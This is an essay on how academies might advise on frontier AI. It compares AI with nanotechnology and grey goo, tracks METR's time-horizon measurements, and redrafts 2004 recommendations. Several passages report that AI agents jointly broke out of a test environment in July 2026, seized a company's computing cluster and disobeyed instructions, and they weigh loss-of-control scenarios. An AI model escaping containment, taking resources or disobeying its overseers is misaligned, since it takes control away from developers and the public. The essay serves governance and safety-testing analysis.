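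In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, looked at nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and concluded that none of them fits AI as a whole. Nuclear controls may be a useful model if dangerous AI needs scarce equipment that inspectors can monitor, but genetic engineering may be a better one if dangerous AI is cheap.

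Vermeer thought the 1974 moratorium on genetic engineering research held because a fairly small community of researchers agreed on the technical risks. Agreement was harder to reach on editing human embryos, which raised ethical questions and involved more people. A 2023 open letter asked for a pause in some AI research, but even many of its signatories ignored it. In Vermeer's account, academies helped in the genetic engineering case because they put into words what researchers already accepted. That suggests that an academy cannot create agreement where there is none.

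He ended with a remark by the scholar Matthijs Maas that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". One way to narrow it down is to ask which features of the nanotechnology and geoengineering cases also apply to AI.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Advisers on AI lack data on hazards, as advisers on nanoparticles did in 2004. IFP, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2026 that researchers had done too little work on the risks of automating AI research, and that officials were poorly equipped to measure or forecast its pace. Commercial secrecy is also a problem in both fields. British nanomaterial firms feared that rivals would obtain their data. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom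 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Experts disagree over whether the worst AI scenario deserves any attention, as they did over grey goo.

The main difference with advanced AI is who can get the evidence. Ken Donaldson's team in Edinburgh could put nanotubes into mice and publish the results. Outside researchers can similarly test an AI model on public sale, but not one that a company is still using only internally. IFP reports that before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026, several of them together broke out of a test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Those models were unreleased, so an academy could not have bought access to test them. A committee on frontier AI would have to settle its access to company records first, ideally in the statement of task.

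The second difference is that AI is more general. The 2004 working group could set most of nanotechnology aside once it had separated free particles from fixed ones. A single AI model can draft a letter or search software for security flaws, so no division by product works as well. The nearest equivalent may be between a model that only answers questions and an agent that can act on other computer systems. Academies have had most influence through their categories, so this distinction might be worth defining carefully. It would have the same weakness as the old one, though, since fixed particles can come loose and the July incident began with models that were supposed to be contained.

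AI is also already in mass use, whereas most Britons had not heard of nanotechnology when the academies surveyed them. A regulator can take a face cream off the shelves, but nobody can recall a model once a company has published its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), because copies can sit on any number of computers.

### Thirteen months at the pace of AI

The British nanotechnology study took 13 months. A committee judging what that delay would mean for AI needs some measure of progress. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that an AI agent has an estimated 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software.

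If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about twelvefold during a 13-month study. METR's highest figure for a public model was 27 hours, so the figure would be about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, by the end of the study. It would grow about another hundredfold before a review two years after publication, like the one the academies asked for in 2004.

The table applies the same calculation to other advisory timetables. Its last column uses a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019 that METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

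| Process | Time taken | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's preliminary report on AI | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| White House task force on AI | 120 days | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| British nanotechnology study | 13 months | 12 times | 3.6 times |
| US consensus studies that science agency staff rated highly | 22 months on average | 69 times | 9 times |
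| Two-year review | 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Eric Drexler's arithmetic about self-copying machines, the "grey goo" scenario, was also correct, but it was doubtful that anyone could build such a machine. METR's curve has years of measurements behind it, which grey goo never had, but it may not continue. Extending it over nine years, the delay before the EU's nanomaterial rules for cosmetics applied, would give 30 doublings and multiply the horizon by a billion, which is further than anyone should extrapolate.

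Recent measurements support the same point without extrapolation. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Twenty months later it was 27 hours, about 32 times longer, though METR had added harder tasks by then. A committee that began work in the spring of 2025 and took as long as a typical American consensus study would still have been writing its report.

Analysts disagree about how much the measure means. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human experts took. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would mean the time horizons grew about 10 to 16 times over 13 months. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

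Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Models also do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

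Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to this exercise. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's horizon with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was widening. If he is right, a report on how AI affects ordinary work would go out of date more slowly than the table suggests. A report on what AI can do to badly defended software might not, because an attacker can try many times and needs only one success.

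Forecasts by the committee's own experts would not solve the problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes having forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November is close to the January forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in between. A committee that had rewritten its text in March would have had reason to rewrite it again in November.

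A report's account of what AI systems can do goes out of date fastest, while its judgements about who should hold the evidence, who should pay for testing and what should count as a serious incident last longer. A committee should therefore avoid recommendations that name particular models or depend on what those models can currently do, and should say what measurement or event would call for action.

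### Three recommendations from 2004, rewritten

The drafts below restate three of the 2004 proposals, adding to each an addressee with the authority to act, an event that prompts action, and a date. They are written as if for a short American report published in the spring of 2027. No academy has recommended these drafts.

| Advice in 2004 | Version for frontier AI | Addressee | Trigger | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
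| Set up a research centre with £5–6 million a year | Give the government's AI testing centre its own budget line of at least $84 million a year | Congress | If Congress does not act, the Commerce Department reserves part of its existing AI money | 1 October 2027 |
| Treat nanoparticles as new substances | Test and audit a changed model as if it were new | The six companies in the September accord | New tools or permissions, a doubled time horizon, or six months since the last full test | 30 June 2027 |
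| Review progress after two and five years | Publish a check on whether each addressee has acted, with replies due in 60 days | National Academies | A serious incident, or six months since the last check | First check in September 2027 |

The testing centre already exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. Congress can move money between departments, which nobody in Britain had the power to do for the nanoparticle centre. A separate budget line would protect dull but necessary measurement work. The date is the start of the American financial year, when a new budget would take effect.

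Neither change guarantees success, since Congress did not fund the 2021 geoengineering plan either. The fallback follows a 2007 suggestion by the Council for Science and Technology that ministers reserve part of a commercial programme for safety. Ministers had not done so, and an American department can move only limited sums without permission from Congress. CAISI could also come to promote the technology whose dangers it examines, as the National Nanotechnology Initiative did. IFP wants CAISI to judge the risks of AI, but also to advise AI companies, run a consortium with industry and help firms stop rivals copying their models. A separate budget for testing would only partly keep those jobs apart.

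The advice on changed models is meant to avoid the mistake in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, under which a more dangerous form of a familiar chemical often triggered no new requirements. The equivalent mistake for AI would be a rule based on a model's name or the amount of computation used to train it. A company can make a model more capable by connecting it to new tools or letting it work longer without supervision, while keeping the same name and using almost no additional training computation.

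A doubled time horizon comes closer to what matters, but it is hard to measure. Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A company and its auditor could argue for months over whether a doubling had happened, much as European officials argued for years over the definition of a nanomaterial. The six-month limit prevents that argument from delaying the test. The drawback is that some companies would repeat expensive tests on models that had hardly changed.

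Compliance is the weak point, as it was for Britain's voluntary reporting scheme on nanomaterials. The academies advised the department that ran that scheme to make reporting compulsory. A committee on AI could instead address legislators, and state from the start that Congress should require companies to test changed models if any of the six has not begun doing so by 30 June 2027. Legislators could still ignore this advice, but everyone would know beforehand what counted as failure. Each company has also promised to try to adopt minimum standards for its safeguards by the end of January 2027, so advice that reached them that spring would come while the standards were new and easier to change.

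At METR's rate, the time horizon would triple even between six-monthly reviews, which would be much more frequent than those in the 2004 timetable. Each review would have to be small. New research programmes cannot produce results in six months, so reviewers should check only whether the money, the tests and the replies exist. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in within weeks, which shows that a standing group can also respond to an incident.

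A deadline for written replies would not have created the British research centre, because ministers had already replied in 2005 without agreeing to set it up. Publishing a check in September might help a little, because it would reach Congress as members were finishing the next year's budget, and they could use it in a decision they had to make anyway.

### What to do with the worst case

The 2004 working group put grey goo in an annex, which let it concentrate on particles that people might inhale. The decision looks right 22 years later, but it does not show that experts should put every extreme scenario in an annex.

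Loss of control over AI differs from grey goo because some parts of it have already happened. Models have disobeyed instructions and left their test environments, and in July some of them cooperated to do so. Nobody has seen a model keep itself running for long against its developers' efforts to stop it, or gather enough resources to cause a catastrophe. But nobody can dismiss loss of control from first principles, as the 2004 group's physicists could dismiss grey goo. The UN panel pointed out that there is no guarantee agents will obey, though this is far from proof of danger.

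A committee could split a scenario such as loss of control into steps and ask of each step whether any theory rules it out, whether anyone has observed it, even on a small scale, and what test would give warning of it. Grey goo fails at an early step, since it needs a machine that nobody knows how to build. Loss of control does not fail that early, and researchers can use its uncertain steps to decide what to test, as they used the comparison of nanotubes with asbestos.

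This would also answer one of Vermeer's criticisms. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that AI catastrophe scenarios were less detailed than those for nuclear war, and that speculative or ambiguous risks were unlikely to produce agreement on rules. The July incident has made one scenario less speculative but has not produced agreement, since the UN panel blamed neglect of basic security as well as the way developers train agents.

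Members who still disagreed could say so, as SAPEA's members did over solar geoengineering. An American consensus committee would find this harder, but it could report a range of views on how likely the worst case is and recommend measures that people at both ends of the range could accept.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposes handling this request in a similar way. Officials would specify which research activities would be dangerous, set thresholds, and shift effort towards safety or useful applications if a company crosses one. People who think a threshold is decades away lose little by agreeing to it. But thresholds may not settle every dispute, since opponents of the SPICE balloon had objections that no numerical limit could have answered.

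A committee that sets a scenario aside should also say what would make it reconsider. The 2004 group's judgement about grey goo covered the foreseeable future, which was a long time for a slow-moving technology. A committee on AI would do better to name a specific event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers and running there for a week.

### Is an academy the right adviser?

The complaint that academies are too slow is partly true, as the table of timetables shows. But before the next emergency, academies could set up a standing committee on frontier AI that can issue rapid expert consultations, like the one the US academies used for COVID-19. Slower studies would still suit questions that will matter in two years whatever the models can do, such as who should be liable when an AI agent causes damage, or what outsiders are entitled to see.

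Standing institutes are better suited than academies to do the testing. CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and METR have staff who can examine a new model within weeks, while a committee of busy professors cannot. But government institutes answer to ministers, who can change their priorities or close them. Congress closed its own advisory body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. METR depends on companies for access, as the redactions in its Anthropic study show. An academy is better placed to recommend what such bodies should test and to check whether they do. This division of labour has worked before, when the National Institutes of Health set up the advisory committee on genetic engineering that Berg's group had asked for.

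Others doubt that AI needs exceptional treatment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They distinguish inventing new methods from building products and from adopting them, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. Rapid progress on METR's tasks therefore doesn't refute their view, because it mostly concerns invention. They recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, and warn that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

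If they are right, an academy has more time than the pace calculation implies. Their advice also fits two of the rewritten recommendations, a testing centre and regular reviews, because both reduce uncertainty whatever AI turns out to be. Repeated testing of changed models is harder to justify on their view, because it would delay useful products. The July incident weakens their claim that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. They could reply that ordinary security would have prevented it, and the UN panel's account partly supports this. An academy does not have to decide between these views of the future, but it does have to say which of its recommendations would waste money if one of them is correct.

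The last objection is that advice on AI can no longer be early, since the companies, the investment and the users already exist. Collingridge's dilemma implies that controlling the technology is now difficult. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes a case of very late advice, on the polygraph or "lie detector". The police officer John Larson built an improved version in 1921, and within a year or so a judge had refused to admit its results as evidence. Employers were more willing to use it. By 1983 they were giving more than a million tests a year in the United States, even though the Office of Technology Assessment found limited scientific evidence that the polygraph worked.

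Congress barred most private employers from using polygraphs in 1988. The National Academies reported on their reliability only in 2003, more than 80 years after Larson's machine, and the article credits the report with a crucial role in keeping polygraphs out of courtrooms. That probably overstates its role, because judges had been sceptical since the 1920s. But the case shows where late advice can be useful. Judges had to decide, case by case, whether to accept the machine's results, and the report gave them reasons to refuse. Courts, hospitals and the regulators of medicines and aircraft will have to make the same kind of decision about evidence that AI systems produce, but nobody makes one when an employee pastes a document into a chatbot.
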